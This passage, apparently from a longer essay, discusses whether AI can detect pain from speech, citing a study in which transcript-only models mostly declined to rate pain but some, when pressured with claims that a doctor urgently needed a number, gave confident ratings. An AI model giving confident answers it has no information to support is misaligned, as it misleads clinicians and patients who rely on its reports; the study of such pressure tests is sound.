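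### A sentence about a canoe

People often don't mention their suffering, even when it is of a kind that has been named and written about at length. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) used recordings of 51 people reading sentences unrelated to pain, such as one about a birch canoe, with one hand in warm or painfully cold water. A simple program that measured features such as loudness and pitch could detect some of the pain. Given one recording made in pain and one without, it would pick the one made in pain about 62% of the time. A similar program that used only a transcript of the words did no better than chance (49%).

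A language model that receives only the transcript can't recover what the transcript leaves out, however much it has read. At best, it can recognise this. When De and Pavuluri asked seven models to rate the speaker's pain from the canoe sentence and others like it, six of them declined at least 99% of the time. The researchers then pressed the models, for example by telling them that a doctor needed a number at once and that they could not refuse. Most either still declined or gave a number with low confidence, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident ratings in 53% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 76%.

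A nurse who has been in pain might hear it in the reader's voice, perhaps partly because she knows how pain changes her own. People born unable to feel pain did worse than others when the accidents were silent. But the program that analysed the recordings had never been in pain, and it had some success with 15 crude measurements, though it may have been detecting cold as much as pain. A model given the patient's voice or image as well as his words would have more information. People interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* used "human touch" to mean several things, including attention to nonverbal cues and sensitivity to the situation, and machines can detect at least some of those cues.

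A transcript of the man waiting for his bowel operation would contain only his assurance that he was fine and his questions about the anaesthetist. A model with a camera could also see that he wasn't reading his book. But to treat that as a reason to ask him another question, the model, like the simulated agents, would need some concern for him as well as information.
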